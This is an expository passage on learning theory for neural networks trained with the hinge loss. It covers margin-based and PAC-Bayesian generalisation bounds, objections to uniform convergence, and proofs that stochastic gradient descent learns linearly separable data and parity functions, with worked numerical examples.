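All these theorems assume that training finds the network with the lowest average loss in the class. Gradient descent may not find it, since the loss is not convex in the weights. If the average hinge loss is within 0.001 of the minimum, the bound on the error grows by only about that order. But usually nobody knows the minimum. An average hinge loss of zero would prove that a network is a minimiser, since the loss can't be negative, but with noisy labels, a network small enough for the theorems to apply usually can't fit every example.

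The limit on nonzero weights makes the minimisation harder still. In the example with β = 2, d = 4, s = 0 and a million examples, the theorem allows a width of about 1,000 but only about 1,000 nonzero weights, ignoring constants and logarithms. Two fully connected layers of that width have a million weights between them, so nearly all would have to be zero, and training would have to determine which ones to keep. Kim and colleagues don't address the computation, and they note that researchers haven't fully studied training under such a constraint.

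*On the rates of convergence for learning with convolutional neural networks* (Yang, Feng and Zhou, 2024) limits the size of the weights rather than the number of nonzero weights. It derives convergence rates, some of them minimax optimal, for convolutional networks with the hinge and logistic losses. Limiting weight size is closer to practice, where penalties on large weights are common, but the theorems still concern exact minimisers.

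The right size of the network also depends on quantities that nobody knows for real data. In the example, the best number of nonzero weights is about 1,000 if s = 0 and about 250 if s = 1, and it also changes with β, d* or γ. The theorems show how the size should grow with n but don't specify the constant factors. Kim and colleagues suggest dividing the data into two parts, training networks of various sizes on the first and choosing among them by their error on the second. Choosing this way adds an error of only about 1/n, so it doesn't worsen the rate. People already choose architectures in a similar way, though without finding the exact minimiser for each candidate.

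The recommended networks are far smaller than many in use, which have more weights than training examples. For a network with ten million nonzero weights and a million examples, log W / n is above 1, so the estimate of the estimation error exceeds 100% for every value of s. A useful bound for such a network has to use a measure of complexity other than the number of weights.

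## What margins on the training data say about test error

Margin bounds depend on the size of a network's weights instead of their number, so they can apply to networks with more weights than training examples. They also apply to whatever network training produces, even if it isn't the exact minimiser. They put an upper limit on the network's test error, based on the size of its weights and how many training examples it classifies with a large score margin. The hinge loss penalises exactly the examples whose score margin is too small, so margin bounds connect a low hinge loss on the training data with a low error on new data.

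### The ramp loss

For a target margin γ > 0, the ramp loss is 1 when the score margin m is 0 or less, 1 - m/γ when m is between 0 and γ, and 0 when m is γ or more. The table shows five training examples with γ = 0.5. Its last column gives a rescaled hinge loss, max(0, 1 - m/γ), whose corner is at γ instead of 1.

| Score margin m | 0-1 loss | Ramp loss | 1 if m is below γ | Rescaled hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
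| -0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The ramp loss lies between the 0-1 loss and the value in the fourth column, so on new data the expected error is at most the expected ramp loss. On the training data, the average ramp loss is at most the share of examples with a score margin below γ. To connect these two bounds, we need to show that the expected ramp loss on new data isn't much higher than the average on the training data.

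With more than two classes, m becomes the correct class's score minus the highest other score, and the argument stays the same.

### Rademacher complexity

Training chooses a network after seeing the examples, so the average loss on those examples may be misleadingly low. Rademacher complexity measures how much a class of functions allows this. To define it for n examples, we flip a fair coin for each example to get signs ε₁ to εₙ, each +1 or -1, and find the largest value of (1/n) Σ εᵢ g(xᵢ, yᵢ) over all functions g in the class. The Rademacher complexity is the average of this largest value over all possible outcomes of the coin flips.

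If the class contains a single function, the signs cancel on average and the complexity is 0. At the other extreme, suppose the class consists of the ramp losses of a set of networks, and for every pattern of signs one of these networks has loss 1 wherever the sign is +1 and loss 0 elsewhere. On average, half of the signs are +1, so the complexity is 1/2.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, start from a standard inequality. (Peter Bartlett also co-wrote the 2006 paper on calibration.) With probability at least 1 - δ over the training data, every network f in the class satisfies

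R(f) ≤ average training ramp loss + 2 × Rademacher complexity of the ramp losses + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The coins come from comparing the training data with a second, imaginary sample of n examples. Swapping a training example with its counterpart in the second sample doesn't change the probability of the data, so each swap can be decided by a coin flip. The factor of 2 appears because both samples contribute to the difference. The last term accounts for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative training set, and is only 0.018 for 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

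The inequality holds for all networks in the class at once, a property called uniform convergence, so it also holds for the network that training produces. But if the complexity is 1/2, the middle term is 1 and the bound is useless.

Changing a score by t changes the ramp loss by at most t/γ. By a standard lemma, the Rademacher complexity of the losses is therefore at most 1/γ times that of the scores. The proof uses a ramp rather than the 0-1 loss because the 0-1 loss jumps from 1 to 0, and a jump has no finite slope.

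For linear scores w·x, with w of length at most Λ and inputs of length at most B, the complexity is easy to work out. The best w points in the direction of Σ εᵢxᵢ, so the largest value is Λ/n times the length of that sum. Because the signs are random, the average length is at most B√n. The complexity of the scores is therefore at most ΛB/√n, and the bound becomes

R(f) ≤ share of training examples with margin below γ + 2ΛB/(γ√n) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

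The number of features doesn't appear in the bound. With Λ = 10, B = 1, n = 50,000 and γ = 1, the middle term is 0.089. Halving γ doubles it to 0.179, but fewer training examples may then fall short of the target margin.

### The hinge loss in the bound

The ramp loss is the rescaled hinge loss capped at 1, so the inequality still holds if the average rescaled hinge loss on the training data replaces the average ramp loss. When γ = 1, the rescaled hinge loss is the ordinary hinge loss. If the linear classifier in the example has an average training hinge loss of 0.03, then with 95% confidence its error on new data is at most 0.03 + 0.089 + 0.018, or about 14%.

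A low average hinge loss also limits how many examples have small margins. An example with a score margin below 0.5 has a hinge loss above 0.5, so if the average hinge loss is 0.03, at most 6% of the examples have such a margin. The ramp loss gives a tighter bound when a few examples are badly misclassified. An example with a score margin of -9 adds 10 to the total hinge loss but only 1 to the total ramp loss.

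### Why raw score margins mean little in a network

In a three-layer ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight multiplies the scores by 8. A score margin of 0.2 becomes 1.6, and its hinge loss falls from 0.8 to 0, although no prediction has changed. Zero hinge loss on the training data is therefore not evidence of low test error unless one also knows how large the weights are.

*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) uses this rescaling to rule out any margin bound that doesn't depend on the weights. Suppose the true error were at most the share of training examples with margin below γ, plus c/(γ√n), where c depends only on the architecture and the inputs. If a two-class network has memorised random labels, multiplying its weights by a huge number makes every training margin exceed a huge γ. Both terms of the bound then shrink towards zero, but the true error is 50% because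 random labels can't be predicted.

A usable measure of the weights has to grow at the same rate as the scores. It should also stay the same if we double one layer and halve the next, because that leaves every score unchanged. The sum of the squared weights fails the second requirement, but the product of the layers' spectral norms meets both. The spectral norm of a weight matrix A, written ‖A‖, is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so the product of the spectral norms is a Lipschitz constant for the network, meaning a limit on how fast its output can change with its input. In the earlier doubling example, the product and the margin both grow by a factor of 8, so the margin divided by the product doesn't change.

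### The spectral bound

For a ReLU network with weight matrices A₁ to A_L, Bartlett and colleagues define the spectral complexity

S = ‖A₁‖ × ... × ‖A_L‖ × (Σ (‖Aᵢ‖₂,₁ / ‖Aᵢ‖)^(2/3))^(3/2).

Here ‖Aᵢ‖₂,₁ is the sum, over the neurons of layer i, of the length of each neuron's vector of incoming weights. (The general version subtracts a reference matrix from each Aᵢ first, for example the identity for a network whose layers only slightly adjust their inputs. Someone has to fix it before seeing the data.) With high probability, every network and every γ satisfy

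R(f) ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + roughly BS/(γ√n),

where B is now the root-mean-square length of the inputs. "Roughly" leaves out constants, logarithms and the small term for bad luck.

The proof replaces the infinitely many possible networks with a finite collection, chosen so that every network has nearly the same outputs as some member. It builds this collection layer by layer. Layer i multiplies any error from the earlier layers by at most ‖Aᵢ‖ and adds a new error. Repeating this step across the layers gives the product of spectral norms. The size of the collection then gives a bound on the Rademacher complexity.

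Bartlett and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If the class contains all ReLU networks whose spectral norms have a product of at most r, its Rademacher complexity is at least proportional to r. Sharpening this argument therefore can't remove the product, although the second factor of S might be improvable.

Suppose, for example, that a network has three layers of 100 neurons with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. Each spectral norm is 1 and each ‖Aᵢ‖₂,₁ is 100, so S = 3^(3/2) × 100, or about 520. With inputs of length 1, γ = 1 and n = 50,000, the complexity term is 2.3, even without constants and logarithms. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it rules out no error rate. Bringing the term down to 1 would take 270,000 examples.

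### The PAC-Bayesian version

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reach a similar bound by adding random noise to the weights. If a network still gives nearly the same scores after a lot of noise, its exact weights don't matter much, and training needed to extract little information from the data to find them. PAC-Bayesian theory measures this information by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, written KL, between the noisy trained weights and a distribution fixed before training. If the noise shifts every score by less than γ/4 at least half of the time, then with high probability

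R(f) ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + 4√((KL + ln(6n/δ))/(n - 1)).

With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each weight, and a Gaussian of the same width around zero as the fixed distribution, KL is the sum of the squared weights divided by 2σ². More noise therefore gives a better bound, as long as the scores stay within γ/4. A perturbation lemma shows how much noise is allowed. Small changes Uᵢ to the weight matrices change the output by at most

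e × B × (product of the ‖Aᵢ‖) × Σ ‖Uᵢ‖/‖Aᵢ‖.

Inserting the largest permitted σ gives a complexity term of about

(B/γ) × (product of the ‖Aᵢ‖) × √(L²h Σ ‖Aᵢ‖_F²/‖Aᵢ‖² / n),

where h is the width and ‖Aᵢ‖_F² is the sum of the squared weights in layer i. For the orthogonal network this is again 2.3. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that the final version of the spectral bound is strictly better than theirs, but their proof is simpler and its constants are explicit. With those constants and the logarithm included, the term for the orthogonal network rises from 2.3 to about 735, and getting it down to 1 would take some 27 billion examples.

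Counting parameters instead of using norms gives a term of about √(L²h²/n), or 1.3 in the example, so the orthogonal network gets a smaller bound from the number of its weights than from their size. The norm-based bounds are smaller only if each weight matrix stretches a few directions much more than the rest and the product of norms is small compared with the margins.

### Refinements of 2025 and 2026

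Trained networks often have weight matrices that are close to low rank, meaning they act on only a few directions. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) uses this by splitting each matrix into the directions it stretches strongly and the rest. It counts parameters for the strong directions and uses norms for the weak ones, and the dividing line can differ between layers. If every matrix has exact rank r, the bound requires about hrL² examples for a network of width h and depth L, compared with h²L² for parameter counting.

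In the 100-neuron example, with the same assumptions about margins and inputs and again without constants and logarithms, the complexity terms are:

| Weight matrices | Spectral bound | PAC-Bayesian bound | Parameter counting | Low-rank bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Rank one | at most 0.23 | 0.23 | 1.3 | 0.19 |

A value below 1 in this table does not guarantee anything about test error, because the table omits constants. With its explicit constants included, the PAC-Bayesian term for the rank-one network is about 74.

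Ledent and colleagues computed their bound for networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on CIFAR-10. For MNIST, they varied the width from 300 to 700 and encouraged low rank with extra linear layers and a penalty on large weights. Their bound grew more slowly with width than the competing bounds did. This is an improvement because the gap between training and test error hardly changed. But they too left out constants and logarithms, so the values are useful for comparing formulas but don't guarantee any error rate. They describe the earlier norm-based bounds as largely vacuous.

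Another refinement replaces part of the product of norms with the actual size of the signals inside the network on the training data. The product describes the case where every layer stretches its input as much as it can, which rarely happens in all layers at once.

*Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (Yi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) improves the noise argument instead. The 2017 proof adds equally strong noise to every weight, so the most sensitive weights limit how much noise any weight can receive. Yi and colleagues let the noise differ between directions and choose it to minimise the KL term. They prove bounds comparable to or tighter than the earlier ones, but this comparison is between formulas and doesn't show that the new bounds are non-vacuous.

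### Bounds with values below 1

Some computed bounds on test error fall below 1, but they generally apply to a modified network. Dziugaite and Roy obtained one in 2017 for networks with random noise in their weights, and Lotfi and colleagues obtained one for compressed language models in 2024.

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, report values below 1 for 30 unmodified networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Their bound uses neither margins nor norms. It divides the space of inputs into 200 regions and depends on how many training images fall into each. With their best division, some of the results are:

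| Network | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 V1 | 13.1% | 23.9% | 39.6% |
| ConvNext Large | 3.8% | 15.6% | 30.3% |
| VIT L 16 V1 | 3.5% | 20.3% | 30.0% |

In each row the bound is the training error plus 26.5 percentage points. The added amount depends on the images and the regions, but not on the network. The theorem is stated for any model and any training method, and it can't be true in that generality. If every image is given a random label from the 1,000 classes, a model that memorises the training set has a training error of 0. The bound is then 26.5%, but the model's error on new images is 99.9%.

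The proof seems to go wrong where it replaces the trained model with a fixed one and averages over the possibilities afterwards. The training error is a fair estimate of the test error for a model fixed before anyone draws the data, but it need not be for a trained model, because that model depends on the data.

Held-out data is enough to certify a network's error. With 50,000 unseen images, the true error is at most 0.6 percentage points above the measured error, with 95% confidence. Bounds computed from training data are mainly useful for explaining why the error is low, and even a vacuous bound could help with that if networks with lower bounds also had lower error.

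### Normalised margins on true and random labels

Bartlett and colleagues tested this with AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. They trained it by plain stochastic gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 and no regularisation. The data included CIFAR-10 with its true labels and with random ones. The network can fit both sets of labels, but when it is trained on random labels in ten classes, its error on new images is 90%.

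The raw score margins had similar distributions for true and random labels. After division by the spectral complexity and the size of the inputs, the margins were clearly smaller for random labels. The normalised margins were far larger for MNIST digits, which are easy to classify, than for CIFAR-10. During training, the product of spectral norms kept growing after the gap between test and training error had levelled off, but the distribution of normalised margins stabilised.

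The result for CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of pictures as CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes, fits less well. Its normalised margins were about as small as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett and colleagues point out that the test error on CIFAR-100 was large too. But CIFAR-100 has real regularities to learn, unlike random labels, so networks with margins of the same size can have learned quite different amounts.

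Predictions with small margins were more sensitive to noise. Adding random noise to the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest margins changed 5.86% of the predicted labels, compared with 0.04% for images with high margins. Penalising large weights did not visibly enlarge the normalised margins and made little difference to the test error. The paper left open whether gradient descent favours large normalised margins.

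### Margins as predictors

Random labels are an extreme case, and a harder test is whether margins can distinguish between networks that have all learned the same real task. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018), by Yiding Jiang and colleagues, tried this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It uses distances to the decision boundary instead of score margins, and measures them at the input and at several layers of the network. In a deep network these distances have to be approximated, for example by dividing the gap between two scores by the length of the gap's gradient.

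The resulting measure correlated very strongly with the generalisation gap, the difference between test and training error. The distances had to be normalised for scale, their whole distribution was more informative than the smallest distance, and their logarithms worked better than the distances themselves. The measure predicts the gap but does not bound it, so it gives no guarantee.

*Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) trained 100 convolutional networks on a two-class task with 10,000 images from CIFAR. The initial weights had standard deviations between 0.01 and 0.05, which led to different test errors. Networks with lower test error had larger normalised margins, and the area under the sorted margin curve predicted how the networks would rank by test error. But only the scale of the initial weights varied. That scale may have affected margins and test error separately, in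 which case the same prediction could fail when something else changes, such as the depth or the learning rate.

In 2019, Jiang and another group of colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks to compare over 40 complexity measures. They systematically varied common settings, including depth, width, batch size, learning rate and weight decay, and checked whether each measure ranked the networks in the same order as their generalisation gaps. For some norm-based measures, networks with a worse bound tended to have a smaller gap. Measures of how well a network tolerates noise in its weights did better overall.

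This is stronger evidence than the AlexNet comparison, because it separates the effects of different settings. It counts against the product of norms as a general explanation, but less against margins themselves, because the norm-based measures contain many other factors and the 2018 measure normalises distances without a product of weight norms.

These older measurements used small photographs and networks that are tiny by current standards. Many later networks contain normalisation layers, which the AlexNet experiment switched off. A batch normalisation layer subtracts the mean of each signal and divides by its standard deviation. Doubling the weights just before this layer also doubles the standard deviation, so the output stays practically the same while the product of the weight norms doubles. The normalised margin therefore needs a different denominator for such a network.

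*The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (Than, 2025) analyses how normalisation layers affect a network's Lipschitz constant. Without them, the constant can be exponentially large or small in the depth. For example, if each of 20 layers stretches some direction by a factor of 2 and passes it on to the next, the total factor is about a million, while a factor of 1/2 per layer gives about a millionth. Normalisation layers can reduce the constant exponentially when the signals entering them vary strongly. This suggests why weight norms alone may be misleading for recent networks, but the result is a theorem about Lipschitz constants, and the paper doesn't repeat the margin measurements.

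Than and Phan report a correlation of 0.986 between the test error of recent ImageNet networks and a quantity they call alignment. But they compute alignment from the network's errors in each region on the validation images. Alignment is essentially the test error with different weights for different regions, so a high correlation is expected and doesn't show that training data can predict the error.

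### The objection to uniform convergence

Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued in 2019 that these bounds may have a more basic problem than loose constants. In their experiments, norm-based bounds could increase with the number of training examples, n, even as the test error fell. The bounds divide by √n, but the norms of the trained weights also grow with n, and can grow fast enough to make the bounds larger.

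They then proved that, for some data and training procedures, no bound based on two-sided uniform convergence can be useful. Two-sided uniform convergence requires that, for every classifier in the class, the training error be neither much lower nor much higher than the test error. A linear classifier trained on the hinge loss is enough to illustrate this.

Suppose each input has one informative coordinate, equal to 0.1 for label +1 and -0.1 for label -1, and a million noise coordinates, which are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 0.000002. The noise vector z then has a squared length of about 2. Training starts at w = 0 and takes one gradient step of size 100 on the average hinge loss of 100 examples. At w = 0 every score margin is 0, so every example is on the sloping part of the loss, and the step gives w = Σ yᵢxᵢ.

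The informative coordinate of w is 10, so it adds 10 × 0.1 = 1 to the score margin of every example, training or new. The noise part of w is Σ yᵢzᵢ, which includes each training example's own noise but is almost perpendicular to the noise of a new example.

| Example | Informative part | Noise part | Score margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 1 | about 2 | about 3 |
| New example | 1 | typically within 0.02 of 0 | about 1 |
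| Training example with its noise reversed | 1 | about -2 | about -1 |

The training hinge loss is 0 and the test error is practically 0, so the classifier has learned the task. Reversing the noise in all 100 training examples gives a second training set, which is exactly as probable as the first because the noise is symmetric around 0. The classifier gets every example in this second set wrong.

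Uniform convergence would require that, on almost every training set, the average error of every classifier in the class is close to its test error. The smallest class we can use contains only the classifiers that this procedure produces from typical training sets. That class still includes the classifier trained on the first set, and the second set is still typical. This classifier gets every example in the second set wrong but has a test error of 0, so the bound on the difference has to be close to 1.

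The margin bound for linear scores therefore fails here. The length of w is about 17.3, the inputs have length 1.42, and all training margins are about 3, so the complexity term 2ΛB/(γ√n) is 1.6, which is above the maximum possible error rate of 1. No better estimate of the Rademacher complexity can fix this. Flipping all the random signs in its definition leaves their distribution unchanged, so the complexity bounds the gap between training and test loss in both directions at once. Nagarajan and Kolter showed the same effect for a ReLU network trained to separate two concentric spheres. They moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, which produced a typical data set on which the network failed.

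The theorem doesn't mean that uniform convergence fails for every network and data set, and the proof relies on the two-sided requirement. In the example, every classifier the procedure typically produces has a test error near 0, which can't be much higher than its training error. A one-sided bound would be enough for generalisation, but using the low test error to prove one would be circular.

In 2020, Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro offered a partial solution by considering only predictors with zero error on the training set at hand. In the example, this restriction removes the troublesome comparison, because the first classifier doesn't have zero error on the reversed set. For a linear regression problem with noisy labels, uniform convergence among zero-error predictors of limited size can explain why the smallest predictor that fits the data perfectly becomes as accurate as possible. They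 proved that two-sided uniform convergence can't explain this.

Another reply, by Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy in 2020, keeps uniform convergence but applies it to a simpler stand-in for the trained classifier. In the example, deleting the noise part of w gives such a stand-in. It has a score margin of 1 on every data point, including those with reversed noise, and it agrees with the trained classifier on almost all new data. Its training error and test error are both 0, so the comparison that ruled out a useful bound for the original classifier does not rule one out for the stand-in. For a real network, though, one has to find a stand-in and prove that it agrees with the network on new data. That was easy in the example only because we knew which coordinates were noise.

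## Proofs that gradient descent on the hinge loss learns

Margin bounds and the convergence rates for exact minimisers both start from a network that is already trained. A proof that gradient descent reaches a low hinge loss must track how the weights change during training.

The flat part of the hinge loss makes these proofs easier. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a batch size of one picks a single training example at each step and follows the gradient of that example's loss, so the weights don't change if the example's score margin is already above 1. A proof can therefore count only the non-zero updates. If there can be at most M of them, the weights must eventually stop changing, and by then every training example has a score margin of at least 1.

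### The perceptron argument

The model for such proofs is the classical analysis of the perceptron. Suppose all inputs have length at most 1, and some vector w* satisfies y w*·x ≥ 1 for every example. The boundary of w* is then at least 1/‖w*‖ away from every input. The perceptron starts at w = 0 and adds yx to w after each mistake. The proof tracks two quantities:

- The product w·w* grows by at least 1 with each mistake, because y w*·x ≥ 1. After t mistakes it is at least t.
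- The squared length ‖w‖² changes by 2y w·x + ‖x‖². On a mistake the first term is zero or negative, so the growth is at most 1. After t mistakes the length of w is at most √t.

Since w·w* can't exceed ‖w‖ × ‖w*‖, we get t ≤ √t ‖w*‖, and therefore t ≤ ‖w*‖². If every input is at least 0.1 from the boundary, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, however many examples or features there are.

SGD on the hinge loss also updates on correct predictions with a score margin below 1. With a step size of η, the squared length of w can then grow by up to η² + 2η per update, while w·w* grows by at least η. The same comparison gives t ≤ ‖w*‖²(1 + 2/η), or 300 updates in the example when η = 1.

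### A two-layer network on separable data

*SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues, 2017) extends this argument to a network with one hidden layer. Its neurons are leaky ReLUs, which output z when z is positive and αz when z is negative, for some α between 0 and 1. Half of the h hidden neurons have a fixed output weight of 1/√h and the other half have a fixed output weight of -1/√h, so SGD trains only the first layer.

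The proof compares the first layer with a reference network W*, in which every neuron with a positive output weight has incoming weights w* and every other neuron has -w*. At each non-zero update, the inner product of the first-layer weights with W* grows by at least √h ηα, because a leaky ReLU's slope is never below α. The squared length of the weights again grows by at most η² + 2η. Because a leaky ReLU's output is its slope times its input, the cross terms in the expansion of the squared length add up to 2η y f(x), and y f(x) is below 1 whenever an update happens.

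The length of W* is √h ‖w*‖, so h cancels. Ignoring the contribution of the initial weights, the number of non-zero updates is at most

(‖w*‖²/α²)(1 + 2/η).

With ‖w*‖ = 10, α = 0.5 and η = 1, the bound is 1,200 updates, regardless of the number of hidden neurons, h. The full theorem has extra terms for the initial weights, which also don't depend on h if each neuron's initial weight vector has length at most 1/√h. Brutzkus and colleagues also construct a sequence of examples that requires at least on the order of ‖w*‖/η + ‖w*‖² updates, so the bound can't be improved much.

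The loss is still not convex in the first-layer weights. But moving the weights slightly towards W* raises every score margin, so the gradient can't be zero while any example has a score margin below 1. Training therefore can't get stuck at a bad stationary point.

### From few updates to low test error

The number of updates also limits the test error. Given the initial weights, the final network depends only on which examples caused updates and in what order. If there were c updates and n training examples, at least n - c of the examples had no influence on the weights. These examples therefore work almost like a test set, and the network classifies all of them correctly.

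Training itself determined which examples to leave out, unlike with a real test set. To allow for this, the proof covers all of the at most n^c possible sequences of c examples. For any one sequence fixed in advance, a network with error rate ε gets n - c fresh examples all right with probability at most (1 - ε)^(n-c). Multiplying by n^c bounds the chance that some sequence produces a network that has an error rate of at least ε but still gets the left-out examples right. This chance is small once ε is well above (c log n)/n. Statisticians call this a compression bound, because c examples are enough to reconstruct the network.

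The theorem of Brutzkus and colleagues bounds the test error by (8M/n) log(n/δ) with probability 1 - δ. For M = 1,200, a million examples and 95% confidence, the bound is 16%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 19 million examples. These are large samples for an easy task, but the number of neurons doesn't appear in the bound.

The guarantee holds because SGD, started from small weights, doesn't reach the networks that fit the training set perfectly but fail on new data. Such networks exist because, with 10,000 examples of 100 features, 204 hidden neurons are enough to fit any labelling of almost any inputs. A bound covering every network that fits the training data would have to include them, so it could not give this guarantee. In a small experiment on images of the digits 3 and 5, networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden neurons all reached zero training loss and generalised well.

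This proof depends on the hinge loss. The logistic loss has a non-zero gradient at every score margin, so every step is an update and every example influences the final weights. The squared hinge loss is flat above 1, but its slope shrinks towards zero as the score margin approaches 1, so an update no longer guarantees a fixed amount of progress. This way of counting therefore doesn't apply to either loss, though that doesn't imply that networks trained on them generalise worse.

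### What the theorem leaves out

The most restrictive assumption is that a linear classifier separates the data. A perceptron can learn such data with at most ‖w*‖² mistakes, so the theorem shows that a large network is not much worse than a perceptron, but it doesn't show any advantage. With noisy labels, there may be no separator w*, and the updates may never stop. The theorem also covers only networks with one hidden layer and fixed output weights.

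Replacing the leaky ReLU with an ordinary ReLU breaks the proof, because α becomes 0 and an update may make no progress. Training can also get stuck in practice. For every finite set of linearly separable examples, Brutzkus and colleagues find weights that are a local minimum with an average hinge loss above 1/2. At these weights, at least half of the examples activate no neuron and the rest already have score margins above 1, so no example contributes a gradient.

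Random initial weights can lead to the same trap, although a wider network usually avoids it. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, each with a 1 in its own coordinate and zeros elsewhere, all labelled +1. SGD never learns an example if the weight on its coordinate starts out negative in every neuron that has a positive output weight. With 16 hidden neurons, 8 of which have positive output weights, the probability that this happens to at least one example is more than 95%. With 32 hidden neurons, SGD reaches zero loss with probability more than 95%.

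### Parity and the first gradient step

Parity is a harder test for training. The input is d bits, each +1 or -1 with equal probability, and the label is the product of k of them. For k = 2, the label is +1 if the two relevant bits are equal and -1 if they differ. The learner doesn't know which bits are relevant, and guessing gives almost no feedback because the product of any other k bits agrees with the label exactly half the time, even if k - 1 of them are right.

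Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, prove that a two-layer ReLU network trained on the hinge loss can still learn the task, because the very first gradient reveals the relevant bits. They choose initial weights that make every score exactly 0, so every example is on the sloping part of the loss. For a neuron with output weight 1, the gradient with respect to the weight on bit j is then minus the average of

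y × xⱼ × (1 if the neuron is active, otherwise 0).

If bit j is relevant, it appears twice in y × xⱼ and cancels, leaving a product of k - 1 bits. If it is irrelevant, y × xⱼ is a product of k + 1 bits. The gradient therefore measures the correlation, called a Fourier coefficient, between the neuron's activity and this product.

If all the neuron's weights are 1 and its bias is small, it is active when most bits are +1. This majority vote correlates more strongly with products of fewer bits, as long as the number of bits is odd. The difference between the two correlations is the Fourier gap. For d = 51 the formula in the paper gives:

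| k | Gradient size, relevant bit | Gradient size, irrelevant bit | Examples needed to see the gap, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | 330 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.00007 | 870,000 |

The last column, 1/gap², estimates how many examples are needed to detect the gap, because an average over B random examples fluctuates by about 1/√B. In general the gap is of order d^(-(k-1)/2), so detecting it takes on the order of d^(k-1) examples.

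### The second stage of the parity proof

The first step uses a weight decay strong enough to erase the initial first-layer weights, leaving only the gradient multiplied by the learning rate. In neurons whose initial weights had suitable signs, the relevant bits now have weights close to 1/(2k) and the irrelevant bits have weights close to 0. These neurons respond to the sum of the relevant bits, which determines the label. For k = 2, the label is +1 when the sum is -2 or 2, and -1 when the sum is 0. A few ReLU neurons with different biases can produce this V shape.

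After this step the first layer stays fixed and SGD trains only the output weights. The average hinge loss is convex in those weights, as it is for a support vector machine, so a standard theorem guarantees convergence. To bring the expected hinge loss down to ε, the proof requires, up to constant factors:

- a width r of 2^k k log(k/ε), so that enough neurons start with suitable signs and biases
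- a batch size of d^k log(d/ε), so that the first gradient is accurate enough
- k³rd²/ε² iterations, nearly all of them spent on the output weights

(The paper's main text has r²d in the number of iterations, but the proof in its appendix gives rd².) For k = 4 and ε = 0.1, the width is about 240 neurons, however many bits there are. With 51 bits, the batch size is at least 7 million and the number of iterations is about 4 billion.

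The theorem requires an even k, because a majority vote has no correlation with products of an even number of bits. It also requires an odd d that is large compared with k⁴. Training worked under much weaker conditions in the experiments. With up to 30 bits and k up to 4, many kinds of network learned the parity within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs at the best learning rate, at batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. The proof doesn't cover these small batches or training in which both layers change throughout.

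Training the first layer is necessary at this width. Barak and colleagues also show that a method that fits only output weights on top of D fixed features fails on some parity unless D or the output weights are very large. For 50 bits and k = 4, there are 230,300 possible parities. If the features and output weights both have length at most 1, then with fewer than about 57,000 fixed features, the expected hinge loss is above 0.5 for at least one parity.

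Here the hinge loss is only a convenience. At a score of 0, its slope is -1 and the logistic loss's is -1/2, so the first gradient points in the same direction under both, and doubling the learning rate for the logistic loss makes up the difference. The second stage requires a convex loss with bounded slope, and the logistic loss has both properties. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) reuses the Fourier gap with cross-entropy to study data in which a simpler parity often agrees with the label but doesn't determine it. If the agreement is strong enough, the gap is larger for the simpler parity, so the network learns it first. In the experiments of Barak and colleagues, the hinge loss, the squared loss and cross-entropy all worked.

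### The parity of all the bits

If the label is the product of all d bits, every bit matters, so the network doesn't have to find a relevant subset. The task is difficult because flipping any single bit changes the label. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning High-Degree Parities* that SGD on the hinge loss learns this full parity after at most on the order of d³ non-zero updates. The network has one hidden layer of at least on the order of d⁴ ReLU neurons. Its first-layer weights start as random choices of +1 and -1, and its output weights start at 0.

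With ±1 weights, w·x equals d minus twice the number of positions where w and x disagree. Whether the number of disagreements is even or odd determines the product of all the bits of x, up to a sign that depends only on w. Each neuron's input therefore determines this product once w is known, although a single ReLU can't compute it. With enough neurons, some output weight vector of length 1 classifies all 2^d inputs correctly, with a score margin of at least √h/(18√d), where h is the number of neurons. The vector of neuron outputs has length at most 2d√h.

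The perceptron bound is the square of the length divided by the margin, or 1,296d³. SGD trains both layers here, but the learning rate is of order d^(-3.5) or smaller, so the first layer barely moves and a version of the perceptron argument still applies. That version limits the number of updates to about 26,000d³. For 50 bits, this is 3.2 billion updates, compared with about 10^15 possible inputs.

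Abbe and colleagues turn the count into a bound on test error without a compression argument. They train on fresh examples and stop after a long enough run without an update. If the network's error were above ε, each new example would cause an update with probability above ε, so a run of K examples without one would have probability at most (1 - ε)^K. For 50 bits, an error of 1% and 95% confidence, a run of about 2,500 examples is enough. The result holds for any distribution of inputs, whereas the Fourier-gap argument assumes all bits are independent and random.

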